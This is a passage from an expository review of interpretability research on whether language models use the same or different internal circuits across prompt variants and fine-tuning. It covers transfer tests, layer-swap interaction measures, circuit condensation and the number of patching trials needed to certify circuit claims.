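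The method could also miss a case where two bands use the same connection at different positions in the prompt, because it keeps or drops each connection at all positions together. The bands did differ in when the model's prediction settled, which was 61% to 72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78% to 90% for rare words. The claim that rare words take more layers is substantive, but it concerns timing and gives no reason to think that the steps differ.

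### A network with two routes

High transfer would mean little if this test gave high transfer in every case, so the researchers built a case in which the route does change. They trained ten small four-layer transformers on prompts made of a cue token, six random tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. Suppose the six tokens are F, K, R, T, B and W, and the query is R. Under one cue, the right answer is T, the token after R. Under the other, the model must ignore the six tokens and give whatever a fixed table lists for R, say M. The model has to memorise this table in training.

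Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers tested whether the rules used different parts of each model by replacing activations with their averages in every layer but the first. In one model, doing this to the attention heads cut copying accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00 and left recall at 1.00. Doing it to the MLPs cut recall to 0.20 and left copying at 0.99. Six of the seven models showed this pattern. The researchers left out the seventh because it also used attention for recall, which shows that a network can follow two rules without having a separate set of parts for each.

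The six remaining models then went through the same search and the same transfer test as Pythia:

| What varies | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, copying | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| Word frequency, agreement | 0.59 to 0.91 | 0.54 to 0.84 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Cue for copying or recall | 0.79 | 0.21 | −0.06 |

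With the two cues, overlap fell to 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from the circuits' sizes alone. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. A whole circuit from one rule scored 0.58 on the other rule's prompts, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give about 0.5. But a circuit from one sample of prompts worked almost perfectly on another sample with the same cue. All six models met criteria the researchers had set in advance.

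So the test can detect a change of route, at least an extreme one. Copying through attention and recall through MLPs are about as separate as two routes can be, and the researchers kept only the models in which the two were separate. A change of route would be harder to detect in a pretrained model whose routes share half their parts.

### Circuits that fail on other variants

The results in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* seem to point the other way. They cover GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four tasks: continuing a repeated sequence, adding numbers, naming the object in a box, and completing a sentence with the name that hasn't been repeated. The researchers wrote 32 variants of these tasks, for example with more boxes, with sums in words, or with "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. They made a circuit for each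 variant from the 5% of connections with the largest estimated effects, then tested it on other variants of the same task. The score is

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ is how far the right answer's logit exceeds a wrong answer's, and "nothing" means that every connection carries values from a different prompt. A circuit fails on a variant if it scores lower than that variant's own circuit by more than a noise margin.

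| Task | Works in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In 93 of the 136 pairs, at least one circuit failed on the other variant. The best evidence for different mechanisms comes from the seven pairs in which both failed. Replacing names with letters made both circuits fail in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on prompts with letters, where the letters' own circuit scored 0.83. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on prompts with names, where the names' own circuit scored 0.73.

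The 86 one-way failures are much harder to interpret. In Qwen, a circuit found using prompts about the first of eight boxes scored 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, where the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. But the eighth box's circuit scored 1.22 on prompts about the first box, well above the 0.80 of the first box's own circuit. (Scores above 1 mean that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does.) The mechanism for the eighth box may include the one for the first, or the search on first-box prompts may have returned a poor circuit.

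The noise margin doesn't settle this, because it accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of search prompts. Circuits from two halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58. It would help to know how well a circuit from one half works on the other, a comparison the Pythia researchers made between their repeated searches.

A circuit that works on two kinds of prompt doesn't prove that they share a mechanism, either. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the boxes circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit from an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its connections, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% were only in the boxes circuit, so it mostly combined parts that the two circuits didn't share. This is less of a concern for the word-frequency results,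 because each band's circuit came only from prompts in that band.

### Why the results disagree

Despite their disagreement, both sets of experiments show that overlap is a poor guide to function. In the 136 pairs, the median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits worked on the other variant and 0.55 when only one did, so comparing only the lists of connections couldn't have distinguished these two groups. The median was lower, 0.45, when neither circuit worked on the other variant.

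Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Changing a word's frequency leaves the prompt's layout and the answer's position unchanged, while asking about the eighth box instead of the first moves the information the model needs. The two papers agree where their tasks are most similar. On continuing a repeated sequence, the task closest to Pythia's copying task, all nine pairs worked in both directions.

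The scores differ as well. *Many Circuits* measured accuracy on copying, which depends only on whether the right answer ranks first. Suppose the whole model's logit for the right answer is 6 higher than for a wrong one, and this gap is zero when every connection carries values from another prompt. The gap is 5.4 with a variant's own circuit and 3.6 with another variant's circuit. Both circuits may still rank the right answer first, so accuracy needn't change. But the other score, the fraction of the whole model's gap that a circuit recovers, falls from 0.90 to 0.60, far more than the typical noise margin of about 0.06.

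Testing whole circuits reveals one-way gaps even in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% on more common words, but circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. A rule that counts every clear shortfall as a failure would probably have counted some of these. The researchers attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. This is plausible, since the gap reversed in four of the five models on the agreement task, where rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger.

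Scoring whole components instead of single connections can hide differences. If a test keeps all of a component's outgoing connections whenever one of them is in the circuit, the accuracy of the shared core in Pythia-1.4b rises by 0.85. With this scoring, even a very incomplete circuit looks nearly perfect, so we would learn little from a transfer test.

Neither score is right for every purpose. A weaker preference for the right answer can matter if someone plans to edit the circuit, but the same steps with a few connections missing could also produce it. Failure in both directions supports the claim that the model reaches its answer in a different way much better than a shortfall in one direction does. The best evidence is a pattern like that of the two cues, where nothing specific to one route helps on the other.

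### Instructions and examples

People can specify a task by describing it ("The capital city of Japan is") or by giving examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at naming antonyms for the same set of words differed by up to a factor of four between prompts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for components that the model uses with both styles. They multiplied each attention head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promoted. On prompts about capitals, some heads promoted words such as "cities", which describe the task, rather than "Tokyo", which answers it. The researchers call these lexical task heads. For 17 simple tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of them appeared with both styles.

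The criterion was lenient. A head qualified if, in at least 10% of the prompts of that style, one of the ten tokens it promoted most was on a list of words for the task. The comparison covered only prompts that the model answered correctly. Patching gives better evidence that the heads have the same function. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activations over prompts of one style, scaled them up and inserted them into bare prompts such as "Japan:" that the model had answered incorrectly. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the activations came from instructions or examples. Activations from a related task, such as naming the currency, didn't have this effect.

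Instructions and examples largely share these heads, but the heads accounted for as little as 10% of performance on some tasks and as much as 90% on others. Earlier researchers had identified another kind of task representation, called function vectors, which comes from mostly different heads for instructions and examples. Whether instructions and examples use different components therefore depends on which group of heads is examined.

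When a prompt failed, the shared heads were usually less active, and strengthening them repaired some of the failures. In those cases the model was using the same parts too weakly. In other failures, the model did the wrong task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", it answered "America" instead of the car's producer, "Dodge", because North Korea could be either the missile's producer or its country. With ambiguous examples like this, the heads for naming a country were more active and the heads for naming a producer were less active. The intermediate quantity that changed was which fact to look up, although the model may have looked it up in the same way.

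### How simple is the map from one prompt to another?

Another approach compares the activations directly, without examining individual components. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images with different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt and looked for a single map that turns the activations under the first question into those under the second. The experiments covered three language models and three models that also take images.

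Some map nearly always exists if it is unrestricted, as with alignment maps. Even a linear map can fit too easily. Llama's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers and the emotion dataset has only 1,920 stories, so a matrix can generally match all the stories exactly, whatever effect the prompts have. The fit is informative only when one restricts the map and tests it on new texts, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte did.

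| Map | What it can do | What it would mean if this were enough on new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Any function | Send each text anywhere | Nothing, because a lookup table would do |
| Translation | Add the same vector for every text | The prompt's effect at this layer doesn't depend on the text |
| Rotation with one scaling factor | Turn and resize the whole arrangement | The same differences between texts, in other directions |
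| Rotation with a factor for each axis | Stretch some directions and shrink others | Some differences between texts count for more |
| Affine map | Also mix directions | The model recombines features by one rule for all texts |
| Nonlinear map | Treat texts differently depending on where they lie | The rule itself varies with the text |

When only the prompt changes, the later matrices stay fixed, whereas in a weight symmetry they rotate to compensate for a rotated vector. Their outputs can therefore be quite different when a prompt change rotates the vector.

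Translation explained the largest share of the change in activations. The researchers also tested the maps causally, by inserting the mapped activations at one layer and letting the model finish its answer. Translation alone already moved the answers towards the second question. It can't change how a model groups texts, however, because it leaves every difference between two texts as it was:

$$(h+b)-(h'+b)=h-h'$$

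Suppose one direction represents a story's topic and another its emotion. A happy story about work is at (1, 1), a sad story about work is at (1, −1), and a happy story about travel is at (−1, 1). The first story is 2 away from each of the others, and adding the same vector to all three doesn't change these distances. If we instead halve each story's first coordinate and double its second, the first story is 1 away from the happy travel story and 4 away from the sad work story, so the stories now group by emotion.

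The real activations regrouped to suit the question, most clearly in late layers. Scaling separate axes reproduced part of this regrouping. An affine map was the simplest map tested that came close, and moving from it to a nonlinear map (a small neural network) helped less than moving from scaling to the affine map. Changing the prompt therefore does more in these models than add a steering vector, although a constant vector explains most of the change in activation values. The test replaced the activation at only one position in one layer, so the rest of the context still came from the first question, and some of the second question's effect may occur elsewhere.

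The model's route to its answer can also change completely when the map is simple. In the transformers trained on copying and recall, swapping the cue adds the same vector at the cue's position for every prompt, before the first layer. This exact translation determines whether the answer comes through attention or the MLPs, like the switch that selected between two procedures.

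## Can outputs alone show that the mechanism changed, and what does it cost to look inside?

A model's answers can rule out many explanations of what changed inside it. For example, a network that still responds to $x_2$ can't have disconnected it. But no number of answers can distinguish two networks that compute the same function. That requires looking inside them, and patching takes much more work than reading answers.

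Such networks can still respond differently to edits. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, compares a lookup table for modular addition with a rule that all the sums share. Suppose the modulus is 5 and both models spread some probability over the wrong answers. The table has 25 entries, each with five probabilities, but the fifth follows from the other four, so the table's predictions can change in 100 independent ways. The shared rule's predictions can change in only four, because it gives each error, such as an answer that is one too high, the same probability for every sum. An edit to the rule that makes that error more likely for 2 + 2 also makes it more likely for the other 24 sums, whereas an edit to one table entry affects only that entry. Lžičař's method tests proposed mechanisms against each other and can't recover the mechanism from the predictions.

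### Three edits with the same outputs

Edit A raised the toy network's threshold from 0.5 to 1.5. Two other edits produce the same answers as Edit A on every input. The early edit leaves the threshold alone and lowers the bias of each hidden unit by 1:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1-1)$$

For two numbers a distance $d$ apart, $y$ is now $d-1$ if $d$ is above 1, and 0 otherwise, so $y$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $d$ exceeds 1.5. The split edit uses a spare hidden unit $f$, which in the original is always 0 and has no effect on the output. The edit sets $f$ to 1 on every input and makes the last stage subtract it, so $y=h_1+h_2-f$.

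The three edited networks all compare a distance with a limit, but they differ in which part of the network does the new work. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, describes a test for differences of this kind. It cuts a base model $B$ and its fine-tuned descendant $D$ at the same layer and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. Let $Y(U,L)$ be how strongly a combination favours the new answer over the old one, where $U$ is the output of the early layers and $L$ is the set of late layers. The effect of swapping in the new late layers is

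$$\Delta_B=Y(U_B,L_D)-Y(U_B,L_B),\qquad \Delta_D=Y(U_D,L_D)-Y(U_D,L_B)$$

after the base model's early layers and the descendant's, respectively. The interaction is the difference between the two:

$$C=\Delta_D-\Delta_B$$

For the toy network, we can cut after the hidden units and let $Y$ be the threshold minus $y$, which is positive when the answer is "same". On the input (2,1), the results are:

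| | Old early, old late | Old early, new late | New early, old late | New early, new late | $\Delta_B$ | $\Delta_D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Early edit | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split edit | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The four-way swap tells all three apart, but $C$ alone doesn't, because it is 0 for both Edit A and the early edit. Rearranging the definitions shows why:

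$$Y(U_D,L_D)-Y(U_B,L_B)=\Delta_B+\big[Y(U_D,L_B)-Y(U_B,L_B)\big]+C$$

The total change is the sum of the change from the new late layers alone, the change from the new early layers alone, and $C$, the part that appears only when both are present. Zhou therefore recommends reporting $\Delta_B$ along with $C$.

### A maths model and its chat relatives

For language models, Zhou runs the base model and its descendant on the same prompt until they first choose different tokens. At that point, $Y$ is the logit of the descendant's token minus the logit of the base model's token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cut is at layer 19 of 32.

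OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On maths prompts, its late layers raised $Y$ by 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed their own. $C$ is therefore about −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The late layers' new ability works about as well on activations from the base model, which never had the maths fine-tuning. This finding is substantive because the late layers could have been useless without their own early layers.

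Chat models from the same base gave a different result. On 1,400 mixed prompts, $C$ ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the final version of Tulu-3. Tulu-3's $C$ was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning and 1.73 after preference training, although these stages differed in data as well as method. More training doesn't always raise $C$. Two models that Zhou trained further on code or biomedical text predicted new text from those fields nearly 5% better, but their $C$ on the mixed prompts was within 0.02 of zero.

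Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned late layers raised $Y$ by an average of 0.76 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 2.44 when they followed the tuned early layers. They made the instruction-tuned model's token the top choice in 22% of cases with the base early layers and 51% with the tuned ones. A researcher who patched only within the instruction-tuned models would have seen only the larger effect and might have concluded that the late layers contained a complete mechanism.

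### The same responses to different cues

These released models differ in so many ways that we can't tell from their values of $C$ which part of training made the difference. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models on the same problems and target responses. Each response was a plain answer, an answer in one of two data formats (JSON or XML), or an answer spelled backwards. In each pair, one model learned to choose the format from an ordinary instruction, and the other from a code with no prior meaning, such as "DAX". Zhou trained both with LoRA, using the same settings and number of updates, and both followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

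| Base model | Training run | $C$, familiar instructions | $C$, invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The invented codes raised $C$ in all six pairs, by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers already represent "answer in JSON", so the late layers can use it immediately, while newly trained early layers must first work out what a new code means. Similarly, the split edit's last stage needs a signal that only the new hidden layer provides.

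However, two of the three Llama models trained on codes still have a negative $C$, meaning their new late layers worked better after the base model's early layers than after their own. The experiment therefore supports a difference between the two kinds of training, but not the claim that new codes always make late layers depend on new early ones. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. Zhou had to replace the original comparison tokens after finding that they rarely matched between the two kinds of prompt. With the target token's logit alone, the average difference is almost the same on Llama, at 4.13, but falls to 2.15 on Qwen. The two models in a pair also receive different prompts, so they give the same responses without computing the same function.

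$C$ is also a narrow measurement, taken at one token where the two models disagree. At randomly chosen later disagreements in the same texts, it was only 56% as large. It also depends on where one cuts the models. Its average across the five instruction-tuned pairs was 1.80 with a cut halfway through the layers and 0.34 with a cut at the last layer. Nobody uses these hybrid models in practice, so their late layers may receive activations they would never normally encounter. Above all, $C$ doesn't identify the heads involved or the variables that pass between early and late layers. A positive value shows that the late changes work better with the early ones, which could be true of either a new algorithm or an adjusted old one.

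### Changing the inside while holding the outputs steady

A model's internals can also change a lot while its outputs stay nearly the same. The training method in *Circuit Condensation* makes such a change deliberately. Each round estimates how much every connection matters for a behaviour and cuts up to 30% of them by replacing their values with those from a prompt with a different answer. It then trains a LoRA correction to reproduce the original model's output probabilities using the remaining connections. The program undoes the cut if accuracy falls by more than five percentage points or if perplexity on other text rises by more than 5%.

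The experiments covered four behaviours in eight models. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the circuit after this training was smaller than the one the best standard search found in the original model. The average reduction was a factor of 8.1. The same procedure with the weights frozen gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32 combinations, so a better search doesn't explain the reduction. In Gemma-3-1B, a small model, three connections were enough to continue a repeated sequence.

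Outputs stayed only roughly constant. The smaller circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test examples, and the retrained models' perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%. It would be hard to tell from these differences that a behaviour now needs only an eighth as many connections.

The retrained models probably reused the existing algorithm, as the box-tracking models did, because searches in the original models had already ranked the surviving connections highly. When the task is to complete a sentence with the name that hasn't been repeated, the circuit in retrained GPT-2 has 24 attention heads, 17 of which have a known role in the published algorithm. A circuit of matching accuracy in the original model has 61 heads, 25 with a known role. The smaller circuit leaves out three of the eight backup heads, which normally take over if the main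 copying heads fail.

The circuits also lost some redundancy. In the retrained models, between 2.5% and 15% of a typical circuit's connections, depending on the task, each reduced accuracy by at least five points when removed individually. In the matching original circuits, the median was zero. The claim that the behaviour now depends on fewer connections is therefore substantive and well supported, though the change is almost impossible to detect from the outputs.

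### Equal accuracy, different circuit sizes

Ordinary training produces such differences too. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry their hidden units' values forward. Each network had six hidden units and learned to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy on the 64 possible six-symbol sequences.

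To find which units carry the answer, the researchers gave a network three symbols, replaced the values of some units with those from a separate run on three symbols, and then let the network read three more. Suppose the network first reads 110, the replacement values come from a run on 100, and the last three symbols are 010. Without the replacement, the network has seen three 1s and answers "odd". If the replaced units carry the answer so far, the network should behave as if it had seen only two 1s and answer "even". The researchers repeated this for all 512 combinations of symbols and every set of units. They defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set for which the network gave the predicted answer more than 90% of the time.

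The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. All thirty networks answer every sequence correctly, but two units are enough to carry the answer in only ten of them.

The researchers found similar differences among six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, including OpenAI's original. They swapped the outputs of attention heads between prompts that repeated different names. They had to swap three heads to pass the 90% threshold in OpenAI's model, but only two in each of the other five, which were trained with a different recipe. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate.

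As with the box-tracking circuits, circuits of different sizes can implement the same algorithm. Internal signals can also differ even when the heads are the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that a single name-copying head can carry quite different signals for different sentence templates while keeping its general role.

### How many trials a claim needs

He and colleagues also worked out how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a network's internals. They look for a rule that confirms the claim when the evidence is strong enough, and that wrongly confirms a false claim with a probability of at most $\alpha$. The number of trials depends on the information distance $D^*$. This is the average evidence per trial against whichever mechanism is hardest to rule out among those that would make the claim false, assuming the best choice of experiments. The result is

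$$\text{average number of trials}\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

No number of trials is enough if $D^*$ is zero, which happens when a mechanism that would make the claim false produces the same data in every experiment the tester can run. Suppose the tester can only choose inputs for the toy network and read its answers, and wants to confirm that Edit A left the hidden units unchanged. The early edit changes those units but gives identical answers, so a rule with a 5% error limit would confirm the true claim at most 5% of the time, however many inputs the tester tried. A single reading of $h_1$ on the input (2,1) would distinguish the two edits, because $h_1$ is 1 after Edit A and 0 after the early edit.

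When $D^*$ is positive, it can still be very small. Suppose the claim is that some set of at most three units succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the best set's true rate is 94%. The hardest false alternative is a network in which that set succeeds exactly 90% of the time. Each success slightly favours 94%, and each failure favours 90%, so the average evidence per trial is

$$D^*=0.94\ln\frac{0.94}{0.90}+0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.10}\approx 0.0102$$

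With $\alpha$ at 5%, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3.00, so at least 293 trials are needed on average. If the true rate is 91%, $D^*$ falls to 0.00057 and the minimum rises to 5,230. Near the threshold, the minimum grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the threshold, so a gap one quarter the size requires about 16 times as many trials (18 times in this example).

Real tests need more trials because the tester doesn't know in advance which set works. In simulated tests with 42 candidate sets, the researchers' method needed a median of about 1,280 trials for the larger gap and 22,500 for the smaller one.

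The theory takes the definition of the circuit as given. A researcher can use the theory to work out how many patches are needed to show that three heads carry an answer, but not whether "these three heads carry the answer" describes the network better than the many alternatives.

### Certified claims in language models

He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The models did the repeated-names task, recalled countries' capitals and answered multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, a search proposed small sets of heads and a pilot estimated how well they worked. Before running the final tests, the researchers wrote down claims such as "at most three heads are enough at a threshold of 90%", along with a predicted number of trials.

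The tests certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 patches per claim. In 89% of these cases, the number of patches fell within the predicted range. Every certified set also passed its threshold on a separate sample of prompts.

All three failures involved a 98% threshold in the smallest model. After 200,000 trials per claim, the leading sets had succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time. Even if the true rate is 98.1%, the formula gives a minimum of about 115,000 trials, and certified claims typically needed about three times their minimum. The rates were therefore too close to the threshold to tell, within the budget, whether the claims were true.

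A common shortcut is to measure all the candidate sets on one batch of prompts and accept the claim if any set passes. This favours sets that did well on that batch by chance. On the six GPT-2 models, the shortcut accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certification method accepted none of the false claims in 3,600 tests.

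The amount of testing needed also depends on the form of the claim. One example is enough to show that some set of three heads is sufficient, but showing that no pair is sufficient requires ruling out every pair. A claim of internal change such as "the circuit grew from two heads to three" combines both forms. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 provide a realistic comparison, although neither is a fine-tuned version of the other. When recalling capitals, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads and the 3-billion-parameter model exactly three, and both are about 100% accurate.

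| Claim at a 90% threshold | Trials |
|---|---|
| Some pair is enough in the 1.5-billion model | 132 |
| Some set of three is enough in the 3-billion model | 100 |
| No single head is enough in the 3-billion model | 1,152 |
| No pair is enough in the 3-billion model | 331,456 |

The last row accounts for nearly all the effort of showing that the larger model needs more heads. Each claim has its own 5% error limit, so a conclusion that depends on several claims could be wrong more than 5% of the time.

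Finding a circuit takes even more computation. The searches and pilots used about 8 million patches, compared with about 335,000 for the 220 certified claims. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result that finding the smallest circuit is intractable in general, because the number of combinations grows too fast. A computer can check all 8,192 subsets of a circuit with 13 connections, but not the $2^{400}$ subsets of a circuit with 400. *Circuit Condensation* made exhaustive checks possible for 19 circuits and found that 11 had no smaller subset that worked. Its training took a median of about three hours per run on one graphics processor, and the checks apply to the retrained model, which may have less redundancy than the original.

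### A circuit that changed size and changed back

Circuit size depends on a threshold, so a tiny change in a success rate can change the reported size. He and colleagues followed one of the GPT-2-sized models through the second half of its training, when its accuracy on the task with names stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

| Training steps | Success rate of the best pair of heads | Circuit size at 95% | Is a pair enough at 93%? |
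|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 95.8% | 2 | yes |
| 250,000 | 93.7% | 3 | yes |
| 300,000 | 94.4% | 3 | yes |
| 350,000 | 94.0% | 3 | yes |
| 400,000 | 96.3% | 2 | yes |

The first change in size reflects a fall of 2.1 percentage points, or about 43 of the 2,048 prompt pairs. With a threshold of 93%, a third head would not have been needed at any point. But someone who looked only at the sizes might conclude that the model had switched to a more complicated mechanism and then back.

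These rates are exact for the 2,048 pairs tested, but a different sample of that size would typically shift each rate by about half a percentage point. The 94.4% at 300,000 steps is therefore not clearly below 95% for prompts in general. The researchers also considered only 14 heads, chosen from the final model, so another pair of heads might have worked better earlier in training.

Any cut-off can cause this, including the rule of keeping the 5% of connections with the largest estimated effects. A connection that drops from just inside the top 5% to just outside it disappears from the circuit, even if its effect has hardly changed.

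The difference between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the five retrained models is much less sensitive to the threshold. The best pair of heads succeeds only 46.6% of the time in OpenAI's model, but at least 90.5% in each of the others. At every threshold from 48% to 90%, OpenAI's model needs three heads and the others need two. All three heads in OpenAI's model are known to suppress the repeated name. Finding out whether the pairs in the other models do the same would require testing which variable they carry.
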